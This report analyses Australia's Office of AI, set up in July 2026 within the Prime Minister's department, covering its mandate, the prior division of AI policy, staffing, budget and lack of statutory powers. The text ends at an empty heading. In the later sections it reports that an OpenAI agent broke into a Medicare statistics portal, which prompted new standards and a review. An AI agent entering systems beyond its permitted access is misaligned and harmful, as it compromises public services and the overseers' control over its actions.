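# Australia's Office of AI: its mandate, place in government, staff, budget and powers

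## How Australia divided AI policy before July 2026

The Office of AI is a public service unit that coordinates the Australian federal government's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 15 July 2026 and placed it in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which advises him and coordinates the work of other departments. The office's first large task is to work with ministers on the Australian Standards for AI, mandatory national rules for large data centres and for AI training, in which models learn from large amounts of data. The government wants to introduce legislation for the standards in early 2027.

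Until that announcement, no single minister was in charge of AI. Different ministers handled energy, copyright, productivity, workplaces, schools and defence, according to The Daily Aus' news explainer *Prime Minister says he is setting up an “Office of AI”*. Albanese described the government's response up to then as "issue by issue, sector by sector".

### Departments, political offices and statutory bodies

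Line departments do most of the federal government's policy work. Each runs one field or several related ones. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Industry department), for instance, covers manufacturing, science, mining and technology. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (the Prime Minister's department) works across all policy fields. Its *About us* lists its main activities as giving advice, coordinating government priorities and keeping Cabinet running. The department also manages relations with the states and territories, and runs a few policy fields of its own, including Indigenous affairs and policy for women. For most subjects, though, a line department is responsible for the programs and laws, and the Prime Minister's department has to work through it.

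The Prime Minister's Office is separate from the department, despite the similar name. It consists of the Prime Minister's political staff, who work under the Members of Parliament (Staff) Act 1984 and give political and policy advice. Public servants in the department must stay apolitical. Ministerial advisers have influence because they are close to the minister, but they cannot direct public servants in their own right, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *The Operating Environment of a Ministerial Office*. The two groups sometimes give a minister conflicting advice, and the minister decides.

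Parliament decides whether a public body has legal powers of its own. An Act creates a statutory body and sets out its powers and duties. The Department of Finance's *Types of Australian Government Bodies* lists several reasons for choosing this form: the work needs independence from the minister or the executive, a regulator has to enforce its decisions in law, the activity needs a distinct and lasting status, or the government wants greater accountability and transparency.

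A body can have this status and still sit inside a department. The Gene Technology Regulator works within the health department but holds an office defined by legislation and acts independently in that role. Comcar, the government's car service, is an ordinary departmental unit with its own brand. The Department of Finance's *Australian Government Organisations Register* classifies a unit like Comcar as one that draws its staff from the parent department and whose spending appears in the parent's accounts. Such units take little to set up, and a ministerial announcement can be enough to mark the start of one. A government can also close one without going to Parliament, whereas a statutory body exists until Parliament repeals its Act, even if ministers have decided to abolish it.

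The Administrative Arrangements Order assigns subjects to ministers by listing the matters and Acts that each department handles. The Governor-General makes the order on the government's advice. It is not a legislative instrument, as the Federal Register of Legislation's *Administrative Arrangement Orders* explains, and a government can use a new order to move a subject from one department to another.

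National Cabinet is a meeting of the Prime Minister, state premiers and territory chief ministers. They can agree on a common position, but under the *National Cabinet Terms of Reference* each government keeps its own powers and remains responsible for carrying out what they agree.

Senate estimates are regular hearings where senators question ministers and officials about how they use public money, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Senate estimates*. The Parliament of Australia's *Consideration of Estimates by the Senate's Legislation Committees* says that officials answer most of the questions and a minister usually attends to deal with policy.

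### Who held which part of AI policy

Governor-General Sam Mostyn signed the Commonwealth of Australia's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2025) on 13 May 2025, and further orders amended it on 1 July that year. Its lists for the nine departments that did most of the AI work do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". AI reached these departments indirectly, because a department deals with both the matters on its list and those that arise under the Acts its minister administers. The Attorney-General administers the Copyright Act 1968, so the Attorney-General's Department handled the question of whether a company may train a model on someone's novel. The communications portfolio handled harmful online material, including material produced by AI systems, under the Online Safety Act 2021.

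| Field | Department | Part of AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and technology | Industry, Science and Resources | Technology policy and its "safe and responsible use"; the National AI Plan |
| Energy and water | Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water | Electricity and water policy, on which data centres depend |
| Copyright and privacy | Attorney-General's | Consultation on copyright and AI; reform of the Privacy Act 1988 |
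| Work and vocational training | Employment and Workplace Relations | AI in workplaces; training in digital and AI skills |
| Schools, universities and research | Education | Framework for generative AI in schools; research grants |
| Communications | Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications, Sport and the Arts | Online safety law; broadband and telecommunications |
| Domestic security | Home Affairs | National security policy on AI; cyber security; critical infrastructure |
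| Defence | Defence | Military research and procurement, separate from the National AI Plan |
| The public service's own use | Finance | Government-wide information technology; GovAI, a shared AI platform for agencies |

Other departments had smaller roles. Treasury reviewed how consumer law applies to AI, the health portfolio examined AI in medical devices and healthcare, and the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade shared responsibility with the Industry department for writing a strategy for international engagement.

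In his 2026 *Speech to Australian Business Economists Conference*, Andrew Charlton named the ministers handling many of these fields. Charlton was assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, working alongside Industry Minister Tim Ayres. He credited Chris Bowen with energy supply, Jason Clare and Andrew Giles with education and skills, Michelle Rowland with defending artists, journalists and publishers, Amanda Rishworth with workplaces, Andrew Leigh with competition policy, and Katy Gallagher with AI in the public service. He called this a "whole of government approach" and presented its breadth as a strength.

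That view has some merit. Officials who already understand electricity markets are better placed than a new group of AI specialists to judge the load from a data centre. But a single problem can fall to several departments. The Attorney-General's Department handled copyright, the Industry department handled patents, trade marks and designs, and the communications portfolio handled support for the arts, so a songwriter worried about AI training had an interest in the work of three departments. A data-centre developer had to deal with the Industry department on technology policy and help with major projects, Bowen's department on power and water, Home Affairs on the security of critical infrastructure, and state and territory governments on approvals.

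Coordination was also split among four departments, whose tasks each covered only part of AI. The Order gave the Industry department coordination of digital policy for the economy, the Department of Finance coordination of data and digital policy within government, and Home Affairs coordination of cyber security. The Prime Minister's department already coordinated national security and intelligence, as well as government administration in general.

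### The National AI Plan of December 2025

Before the Office of AI, the government's main attempt to bring its AI policies together was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The government released it on 2 December 2025, according to the department's *Australian Government response* to a Senate inquiry on AI. Ayres and Charlton signed the foreword. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. It groups the government's work under nine actions, from building infrastructure to taking part in international rule-making.

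Much of the plan lists work already under way. It cites more than A$460 million in AI-related funding, which it describes as already available or committed. Over A$362 million of that is grants through bodies such as the Australian Research Council and the National Health and Medical Research Council. The new or developing items included a funding round to help researchers and businesses commercialise AI, an AI Safety Institute to test and study AI risks, and national principles for data centres, which the government turned into published expectations in March 2026.

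The ministers chose to rely on existing law to regulate AI. Australia's consumer, privacy, workplace and safety laws mostly apply whatever technology a business uses, and the plan left each agency and regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. The argument was that sector regulators have the expertise and can respond in proportion to a particular risk. Regulators would report any gaps to the AI Safety Institute, and the government would consider targeted changes to the law. Labor thereby rejected the standalone AI legislation that its former industry minister Ed Husic had urged, as Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) reported.

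The plan had no named coordinator. It made "the government" its steward, with a duty to provide "national leadership and coordination", and did not assign that duty to a particular minister or agency. Several bodies had leading roles within narrower limits:

- The National AI Centre, the government's lead body for helping industry gain from AI, was to advise businesses and charities on adoption.
- Home Affairs led on national security policy for AI.
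- The AI Safety Institute was to share information across government and support a coordinated response to harms, while portfolio agencies and regulators kept their own decisions.

The Industry department came closest to being a general coordinator, since it published the plan and its ministers introduced it. But the plan gave it no authority to settle disagreements between, for example, the Attorney-General and the ministers seeking investment. The government undertook to measure progress using official statistics, labour market reports and surveys of AI adoption, but it set no timetable for a public progress report and made no agency responsible for producing one. Existing crisis arrangements would apply to a major AI incident, but the government had still to "consider" how to keep roles and responsibilities clear.

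Critics at the time objected to the plan's pace and funding. Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney welcomed its direction in comments carried by Canberra Daily, but wanted urgent action, above all on privacy reform. Sue Keay, director of the UNSW AI Institute, said the framework listed what the government should be doing without committing real investment or showing urgency. The lack of a coordinator is indirectly relevant to these complaints, because the plan depended on many ministers acting at once and nobody had the specific job of noticing when one of them stopped.

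### The pressure on Albanese by mid-2026

In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, the journalist Karen Middleton (2026) writes that by the following winter the federal government had gone from notable caution about AI to open enthusiasm within two years, while still promising to uphold local laws and protect Australians. Charlton told her that the two aims depended on each other, because the economic opportunity would not arrive without safety and public confidence. Pursuing both aims became harder as the sums of money grew.

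State governments were competing for investment, Middleton writes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted plans announced between 2023 and 2025 for Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion, including $20 billion from Amazon. A state that wants such a project has a reason to offer easier terms than its neighbour, and the federal government could not simply order it to stop. The national data-centre principles, which the federal government was developing with the states and territories, were partly a response to this competition. The federal government was also exploring coordinated approvals for projects that met the principles.

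The technology industry complained that policy lacked coherence. A case from the days before Albanese's speech shows how the divided system could delay a decision. The Daily Aus reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had said its $21.6 billion investment plan in Australia depended on clarity about copyright. Attracting that investment was a goal of the Industry department's plan, but copyright was in the Attorney-General's portfolio. The government had already ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work, but had not yet decided what further changes to copyright law it might make for AI.

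Labor itself was divided. Middleton reports that some in the party wanted as little regulation as possible and were prepared to offer legal exemptions to attract the leading AI companies, while others wanted to restrict the technology tightly. Artists had feared for some time that one such exemption might let foreign companies investing in data centres train their systems outside normal copyright law. Husic's unsuccessful push for a separate AI Act was a public sign that some in Labor wanted firmer rules.

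With the party's national conference approaching, Albanese took over the argument himself. In Middleton's account, he used a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July to define and defend a single policy supporting innovation, data centres and regulation together. The pressures she describes help explain the timing of his intervention. They do not explain why he chose a unit in his own department over a dedicated minister or a statutory regulator, either of which could also have given AI policy a single point of responsibility.

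## The announcement of 15 July 2026 and the mandate it gave

In his University of Sydney speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese gave one short reason for setting up a coordinating office. He said an "issue-by-issue" response had been natural until then because AI "touches on the work of every Minister and Department". But he argued that AI needed a coordinated approach, like those earlier governments had taken to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. He did not discuss giving the job to a dedicated minister or a regulator.

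Albanese spent much more of the speech on why Australia needed national rules quickly. He argued that because AI companies need land, electricity and computing hardware, a country with plenty of space and sunlight can attach conditions before it lets them build. Once they have built "whatever they want, wherever they want", he argued, the government cannot reopen the negotiation. He compared this with social media, where he thought the world had acted a decade too late.

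Albanese also worried that others would write the rules if Australia went to the global market as "a disparate collection of states and councils and companies". In *Television interview*, the transcript of his appearance the same day on the public broadcaster's 7.30 program, he compared the risk to bidding for sporting events, where an operator promises to choose one state over another in return for a bigger incentive. Much of the coordination he wanted was therefore between the federal government and the states. The Prime Minister's department already manages those relations, which is a fair argument for putting the office there, although Albanese did not make it in those terms.

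"Issue-by-issue" is slightly unfair to his own government. The Industry department had written the National AI Plan and coordinated the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), consulting the Prime Minister's department, Defence, Foreign Affairs and other agencies. But before July no agency had the job of getting ministers to agree on a single bill, which is harder than compiling a joint document.

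### Aviation and genetics as precedents

Albanese mentioned the two precedents in a single sentence and did not say which decisions he meant. In aviation, Parliament passed the Air Navigation Act 1920, and the following year the government set up a Civil Aviation Branch in the Department of Defence, a line department. The branch was a regulator from the start, backed by the Act, and it registered aircraft and licensed pilots.

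The Constitution also limited national control of aviation. In 1936 the High Court ruled that the federal government could not regulate all flying within a state, in a case about a pilot who had flown in Sydney without a current licence (*R v Burgess; Ex parte Henry*). Voters rejected a constitutional amendment to give it that power the next year, and the states then passed their own uniform laws.

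Regulation of gene technology developed more slowly. For most of the 1990s, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee vetted experiments under guidelines that had no general legal force. In 1999 the government created Biotechnology Australia, through which five departments coordinated non-regulatory policy. Parliament then passed the Gene Technology Act 2000, and the Gene Technology Regulator began work in 2001 under a scheme agreed with the states. Other regulators remained responsible for food, medicines and farm chemicals.

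The history supports Albanese's general point that a new technology can need national rules and that the states have to be part of them. It gives weaker support to the office itself, because flying and gene modification both ended up with a regulator whose powers came from an Act. The closest match to the Office of AI is Biotechnology Australia, which coordinated departments and did not regulate anybody. Flying and gene modification are also easier to define than AI, which a school, a bank and an army may all use for different purposes.

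### Three official descriptions of the job

The government described the office's task in three places, using different verbs each time. In the speech, Albanese said it would "co-ordinate the design of our new Australian Standards" and "bring together the work that Ministers across Government are undertaking". In the accompanying media release, which shares the speech's title, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton wrote that the office would "accelerate implementation of the Australian Standards on a national level". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says on its web page *Office of AI* that the office will coordinate across agencies to "design and legislate" the new standard and "unlock AI training in Australia".

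To coordinate the design of rules, officials in a central department collect proposals from the departments that know about energy, water or copyright, find where they conflict, and prepare a version that ministers can approve. The office would succeed at this if Cabinet received one workable proposal, and it would not need to be the expert on any of the subjects.

"Bring together" is much looser. It could mean a shared work program with deadlines, or little more than regular meetings and a list of what everyone is doing. The department's page states that the purpose of this work is to make sure AI investment benefits Australians and fits the country's values and interests, but it doesn't specify a product or date.

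Accelerating implementation is an odd task for July 2026, because the standards did not yet exist. The government had only its March expectations for data centres, which it planned to turn into binding rules. On a generous reading, the phrase covers the steps needed to bring those rules into force: agreement with the states, consultation and a bill. It could also mean that the office would oversee compliance afterwards, but none of the three texts gives the office that role. When the 7.30 presenter, Sarah Ferguson, asked who would make sure that a data centre stayed within its energy and water limits, Albanese said that the limits would be conditions of approval and that many planning approvals come through state and local government.

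"Legislate" needs a similar qualification, because only Parliament can legislate. Officials can settle the policy, get Cabinet's approval, instruct the government's legislative drafters and support the minister who takes the bill through Parliament. The department's sentence also begins with "coordinate across Australian Government agencies", so the office shares this work with other agencies.

The wording in the speech is the most reliable guide of the three because it matches what Albanese told Ferguson when she asked whether the office would make the final decisions on safety, planning, workplaces and copyright. He said those decisions would be for the Cabinet Room and the office was "a coordination body at the highest level of government". Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, describes the task in almost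 the same terms as the speech. The office's only firm deadlines, a National Cabinet discussion in August and legislation early in 2027, came from the wider program. The announcement did not specify what the office would do after the bill passed.

### Attracting AI training while setting limits on it

The department's word "unlock" gives the office a role in promotion as well as regulation. Albanese had already stated the aim in his speech, saying that the government was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment" and that Australia could be more than "a data warehouse for AI products made overseas". Frontier AI refers to the most advanced models. A data centre can run finished models for customers without anyone developing a model in Australia, whereas training would bring some of the development work to the country.

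The same office has to help write conditions that make training more expensive or stop a company from using particular works when an artist refuses permission. Albanese argued that clear conditions attract investors, who would get faster approvals and a simpler way to show that they complied. Niloufer Selvadurai, a technology law professor at Macquarie University, made a similar argument in the Science Media Centre's *Albanese announces Office of AI*, a collection of expert comments. She said that technology companies want regulatory certainty as well as tax incentives, and that predictable approvals reduce their risk.

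This works reasonably well for electricity and water, where a company can estimate the cost of underwriting a new power supply and decide whether a quicker approval is worth it. Copyright is harder because Albanese promised artists control over the use and price of their work. A developer that wants to train on millions of works cannot know in advance what they will cost or whether every owner will agree. Anthropic had tied its planned investment to this question. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*. Ferguson asked Albanese if he was prepared to see the company walk away. He replied that he was confident Australia's advantages would bring significant investment, which left open what the government would do if they did not.

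Daswin De Silva, a professor at La Trobe University, was more sceptical in his comments to the Science Media Centre. He thought, rightly, that the economic, social, security and environmental aims conflicted with one another. He also suggested, while acknowledging that this was a guess, that the main reason for the announcement was the prospect of AI companies building data centres in Australia. He expected the largest American AI companies to dictate many of the terms.

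In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on the standards that still sought both to attract data centre investment and to set conditions on it. Its introduction says that investment "must be on terms that work for Australians" and that the country "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". In November, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, called for Australia to "attract training compute" and named the existing copyright licensing arrangements as the main barrier (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

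A single team doing both jobs can find out early which conditions would drive a project away and which ones companies are merely complaining about. But a team responsible for unlocking training has a reason to treat the remaining limits as obstacles, and outsiders may find it hard to see where it made concessions.

### The ministers and the work they kept

In the speech, Albanese named Ayres and Charlton as the ministers the office would work with most closely. He then went through other ministers' AI work and described most of it as already in progress. The Attorney-General, he said, "has been facilitating" consultation, and the employment minister "is engaging" with employers and unions. He did not transfer any of this work to the office.

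| Minister | Task described in the speech | Part of the standards announced in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and Innovation, with the assistant minister for the digital economy | Working closely with the office | Yes |
| Climate Change and Energy | Working with state and territory ministers and energy market bodies | Yes, for data centres |
| Attorney-General | Consultation on copyright and protection for artists | Yes, for AI training |
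| Treasurer | AI's role in the productivity agenda | No |
| Employment | Talks with employers, workers and unions about AI at work | No |
| Education | Talks with state and territory ministers about AI in schools | No |
| Communications | Design of a digital duty of care, a planned online safety obligation | No |
| Deputy Prime Minister and Home Affairs | National security, with their agencies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners | No |

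Albanese also mentioned the risks of chatbots to children, and AI's connection with skills and manufacturing. He left out Katy Gallagher's work on AI in the public service.

The standards were narrower than some of the coverage suggested, as the last column of the table shows. Before the speech, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) described standards dealing with energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights. The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, described the office as coordinating "Australia's response" to AI as a whole. In the media release, Albanese and colleagues limited the new framework to "large data centres and AI training". A teacher who wants guidance on students using chatbots, or a worker whose employer has introduced AI monitoring, would find little in such rules.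 Their concerns fall under the office's vaguer duty to bring ministers' work together.

Within days of the announcement, the government was still making important AI policy outside the standards. It released separate priorities for consumer safety on 20 July, the date given in Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation*. Rowland, Wells and colleagues' *AI Consumer safety priorities* was a joint release from six ministers, including Ayres and Charlton but not the Prime Minister.

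The official description of the standards stayed fairly narrow for the next two months. After its meeting on 26 August, National Cabinet (2026) referred to minimum requirements for large data centres, covering energy, water and land use, and to "conditions associated with delivering AI training". The leaders also said the federal law would complement state planning and approval processes without duplicating them. In the September paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet presented the standards as a complement to the National AI Plan and to the government's safety priorities, including the digital duty of care and better privacy safeguards.

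By early October, International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) was including the safety of frontier models among the subjects of the consultation. The larger change came on 10 November, after the government had learned that an OpenAI agent, an AI system able to act on its own, had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. Albanese announced six further standards, which So listed. Companies would have to:

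- keep security controls in place while developing and deploying models
- identify and reduce major risks
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond as rules and technology change

These additions extended the planned law beyond buildings and training data to how AI companies develop and release their models. They gave the office more to design but no enforcement role. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would impose penalties, and the AI Safety Institute, in the Industry department, would assess the models. The standards still did not cover work or schools.

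### The claim to be first in the world

Albanese said that Australia would bring "these issues into a single, national framework" before any other country did. It is unclear which issues he meant. He had just discussed the location, energy and water use of data centres, and copyright shortly before that. SBS News applied the quotation to a longer list that included education and labour rights. The media release was more specific. In it, Albanese and colleagues said that a framework for large data centres and AI training would be the first that any government had legislated.

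The claim would be wrong if it were about AI law in general. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk, and requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Vitomir Kovanović of Adelaide University cited the Act in comments to the Science Media Centre and called the Australian announcement "about three years late". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, supports the industry, including its data centres, and places duties on companies that provide AI, so Australia was also not the first to put promotion and regulation in one national law.

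The version in the media release is more plausible. The EU's AI Act does not regulate where companies build data centres or require them to pay for new electricity generation, and reporting on data centres' energy and water use falls under separate EU energy-efficiency rules. The Korean law encourages data centres but does not impose the power and water obligations that Australia has proposed. A single Act that set binding conditions on a data centre's location, power and water, and on the creative works a company may use for training there, would be unusual and quite possibly the first of its kind.

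But Australia has not passed such an Act. In November, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted Albanese saying that Australia "is the first mover in this space". The bill was then still months from Parliament, and duties on model safety, where the EU already had binding rules, were about to be added to it.

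## Where the office sits, who runs it, and its staff, budget and powers

Fergus Hanson heads the Office of AI. In its first three weeks, the Prime Minister's department listed only one other senior official there, Peter Good, an assistant secretary. The government created the office by announcement and did not say at the time how many people it would employ or what it would cost. The office has no legal powers of its own, so its influence comes from advising the Prime Minister and helping ministers reach agreement.

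### Its place in the department

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C 2026) included the office in an organisation chart on 23 July, eight days after Albanese's speech. The department has four main levels of senior official. The secretary runs the department, deputy secretaries run groups, first assistant secretaries run divisions and assistant secretaries run branches.

The office is listed among the units of the Governance and Corporate Group, after the division for digital systems and security and before Australian Government Consulting, the public service's in-house consulting business. Hanson therefore probably reports to the group's deputy secretary, Cameron Gifford, who reports to the secretary, Steven Kennedy. This is an inference from the order of the entries, because the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet does not mention a deputy secretary on the office's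 web page.

McHugh reported in *Anthony Albanese to create new 'Office of AI' under his department's control* that the Prime Minister was bringing coordination of AI policy under his control. This is true in that he is the department's most senior minister, but if the inference about Gifford is right, two layers of officials stand between him and Hanson. A prime minister who cares about a subject can still call the person in charge of it, and an organisation chart doesn't show how often that happens.

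There is a case for placing AI policy in the Governance and Corporate Group, although the choice looks odd because the group also handles the department's staffing, finances and computers. The group includes a legal policy branch, a branch that deals with Parliament, and liaison officers for the Senate and the House of Representatives, all useful to a team that has to help produce a bill by early 2027.

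Most of the department's specialists in the areas the bill will cover work in other groups. The Economy, Industry and Resources Group has separate branches for climate change and energy, for infrastructure and communications, and for "Industry, Science and Digital". The branch for relations with the states is in the Social Policy and Cabinet Group, along with the Cabinet Secretariat, and a third group handles domestic security. Hanson's team therefore has to coordinate within its own department before it works with other departments.

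The Office of AI's work is most likely to overlap with that of the Industry, Science and Digital branch, under Cate Setterfield. Going by its name, the branch would normally advise the Prime Minister on the Industry department's technology proposals, and it remained on the chart after the office was added. The Industry department is the only other department named on the office's web page, so its officials may now deal with two teams in the Prime Minister's department. In describing the office, the government has not explained how the two teams divide the work.

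A third team, separate from Hanson's, handles the department's own use of AI, including questions such as which chatbots staff may use. Justin Keefe, who runs the digital and security division, is the official accountable for that use, according to AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, a web page tracking changes to the department's published statement on AI. The department has also appointed a chief AI officer to oversee adoption.

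Several people around Hanson changed jobs in the office's first weeks. On 27 July PM&C (2026) listed Gifford as secretary in Kennedy's place, with Andrew Walter beside Gifford at the head of the Governance and Corporate Group. Kennedy was back on the chart by 3 August. By then the division that includes Setterfield's branch had a new head, and its energy and infrastructure branches had new assistant secretaries. Some of these changes were probably leave cover. Even so, a new coordinating team needs to know whom to call, and Setterfield was the only one of the division's four assistant secretaries to hold the same post throughout.

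Kennedy, a former Treasury secretary, already had some experience of how hard it can be to control AI from the centre of government. According to Middleton, he told a meeting of economic leaders in 2025 that the government had tried to stop public servants using personal AI accounts for work, but that the ban was unenforceable because so many were already doing it.

### Hanson and the senior staff

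Albanese and the two industry ministers did not name a head of the office in their media release of 15 July, but Hanson and Good were both on the chart by 23 July. Hanson's title, "Head of Office", does not indicate rank. Hanson could be at the level of a first assistant secretary or more senior.

Good is an assistant secretary, but his responsibilities are unclear. The department names every other assistant secretary's branch or post, such as "Fiscal Policy" or "Pacific", but it wrote "(no title)" for Good in all three charts. This suggests that it had not yet settled how to divide the office's work.

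The chart that PM&C (2026) issued for 3 August allows a comparison with two other special units in the department.

| Unit | Head | First assistant secretaries below the head | Assistant secretaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI | Fergus Hanson, Head of Office | 0 | 1 |
| Office for Women | Padma Raman, Executive Director | 1 | 3 |
| Fuel Supply Taskforce | Anthea Harris, Taskforce Coordinator | 1 | 2 |

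The Office for Women had branches for economic policy, for gender-based violence and social policy, and for gender equality systems and partnerships. The Fuel Supply Taskforce had teams for energy policy and for data and reporting. The chart lists both units directly after the secretary and his chief of staff and before the groups, so their heads probably report directly to Kennedy. The Office of AI had fewer senior people and, if its entry is in the right place, a lower position.

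An ordinary policy division can also be larger than the office. The division that includes Setterfield's branch had four assistant secretaries, each with a defined subject, while Hanson had one assistant secretary for work that involves energy, water, planning, copyright and investment.

The comparison shows that the government began the work with a small leadership team, despite the tight deadlines it had set, but it doesn't establish much more. The chart covers only senior posts and leaves out everybody below assistant secretary. The office was also less than three weeks old on 3 August, and units of this kind can change size quickly. The Fuel Supply Taskforce, for example, had a third branch, for legal policy, engagement and governance, on 27 July but had lost it a week later.

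### Staff and money

Neither the July media release nor the office's web page gives a headcount or a budget, and the organisation charts show only senior posts. The May 2026 federal budget came out two months before the media release, so it did not provide for the office by name.

The office joined a department that was due to shrink under that budget. CPSU (2026), the public sector union, compiled a table of budgeted staffing in which the Prime Minister's department falls from 1,222 people to 1,154, a cut of 5.6 per cent. The Industry department, the office's main partner, was to fall by only 1.4 per cent, to 3,296, about three times the size of the Prime Minister's department.

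Hanson's staff could have come from new positions, other parts of the Prime Minister's department, or other departments willing to lend people. Borrowing from the Industry department would bring in expertise quickly, but it would take people from the department that has to do much of the detailed work. Moving staff within the Prime Minister's department would leave fewer people for its other subjects.

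As a very rough estimate, an office with one assistant secretary might have about 25 staff. The department has 1,154 staff and its 3 August chart shows about 45 assistant secretaries, which is around 25 staff for each. The office could easily have ten or forty, because branches vary greatly in size and the charts do not show borrowed staff.

The New South Wales government's Office for AI is a comparable unit at state level. It was looking for 13 more staff when it appointed Daniel Roelink as its first director, according to iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director*, which would make a team of 14. Roelink described the office's work as setting guardrails, building skills and promoting good practice, which differs from preparing national legislation.

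The office's budget is harder to trace than its staff. Parliament provides a department's running costs as a general sum, and the secretary decides how to divide it among the department's units. Kennedy could therefore have started the office without asking Parliament for more money. If the government decides on new funding, it would normally publish the amount in a budget or in the mid-year update, usually released in December. If Kennedy covers the cost from existing funds, the spending may never appear as a separate line.

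The department's annual report for 2025–26 covers the year that ended on 30 June, two weeks before the office existed. The first full account of the office's early spending would be in the 2026–27 report, and the government hopes to have introduced the bill by then.

Senate estimates hearings can provide an answer sooner. A senator can ask how many people work for Hanson, which departments lent them and what the office has spent on consultants. If officials don't have the figures with them, they can take the question on notice and reply in writing. Earlier hearings don't help because senators examined the Prime Minister's portfolio on 7 and 8 October in the Parliament of Australia's *2025-26 Supplementary Budget estimates* (2025), nine months before the office opened.

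Senate estimates hearings also divide the subject between two committees, one that questions the Prime Minister's department and another that questions the Industry department. A senator who asks why a particular rule is late may hear from officials in the Prime Minister's department that the expertise is in the Industry department, and from Industry officials that the Office of AI is responsible for coordination.

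In November, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended more direct scrutiny. Its more than 40 recommendations included creating a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI permanently, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported. The new committee could follow the office's work across departments. The government had not yet responded.

### An office without an Act

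In the media release, Albanese and the ministers announced that the office would exist within the Prime Minister's department, "effective today". They did not cite an Act, a regulation or a change to the Administrative Arrangements Order. A new unit inside a department does not need any of these, because the secretary decides which teams work on the department's subjects.

The office is legally part of its parent department. Hanson can approve spending or sign a contract only with authority delegated by the secretary, and any contract would be with the Commonwealth of Australia. Freedom of information requests for the office's documents must go to the department.

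Hanson's position appears to be an ordinary public service job. PM&C's 3 August chart marks Kennedy's position as a statutory appointment, but not Hanson's. The government can probably move Hanson more easily than a statutory office-holder, who often has a fixed term and some protection against dismissal.

Like the Office of AI, the Cyber Incident Review Board relies on a department for staff, but its powers come from the Cyber Security Act 2024. The board examines serious cyber incidents after they happen. The Act sets out the board's functions, protects its independence and provides for the chair's appointment and pay. It also allows the board to require certain organisations to produce documents. Parliament has given the Office of AI no comparable powers.

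### What the office can do

The office can bring people together and ask for their views. Its most visible work in its first months was a public consultation on large data centres and AI training, which ran for three weeks from 18 September. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026) lists subjects including energy, water, the location of projects, workforce skills and the size at which a data centre should come under the rules. The department planned to consider the submissions alongside meetings with selected groups and its work with state and territory governments.

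The department's stated purpose was to "inform future decision making and advice to government". The office mainly produces advice. Its staff can reduce hundreds of pages of comments to a few choices for ministers, explain what each would cost and recommend one. Writing the options gives staff considerable influence over the result, particularly when ministers are short of time.

Suppose energy officials want every large data centre to pay for new electricity generation before it opens, and industry officials think this would drive investors away. Hanson's team can call both sides in, ask for their evidence and look for a compromise, such as a longer deadline for the new supply. If the two sides still disagree, the team can brief Albanese on the dispute. Neither department has to accept the team's view at this stage.

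Next, a minister, rather than an official, has to bring the proposal to Cabinet, after other departments have commented on the draft. The Prime Minister chairs Cabinet and controls its agenda. The office's position helps most here, because its advice goes to the person who decides when ministers will discuss the dispute. Once Cabinet has decided, its members have to support the decision and their departments have to carry it out.

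A line department such as Industry could do much of this work just as well, including holding meetings and drafting papers. But when Industry presses the energy department to compromise, it does so as an equal with an interest in the outcome. Officials take a request from the Prime Minister's department more seriously because they know an unresolved argument may soon reach the Prime Minister.

The department's response to the OpenAI incident shows how far this authority can go. On 24 September it published its *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the government's arrangements for cyber incidents involving AI. The department led the review, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which runs Medicare payments. The department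 undertook to examine reporting duties, how information is shared within government, and whether existing offences and penalties were strong enough.

The review was out by 10 November, less than seven weeks later, which is quick for work involving several agencies. The department did not need a new Act to do it. The review made 18 recommendations and the government accepted all of them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

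It is unclear how much credit the Office of AI deserves. The Prime Minister's department did not name the office in the terms of reference, although it said the review would inform the Australian Standards for AI, which the office was helping to design. Hanson's staff may have contributed, but the department took the lead on a major AI problem in its own name, so the episode is better evidence of what the department can do than of the office's role within it.

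### What it cannot do

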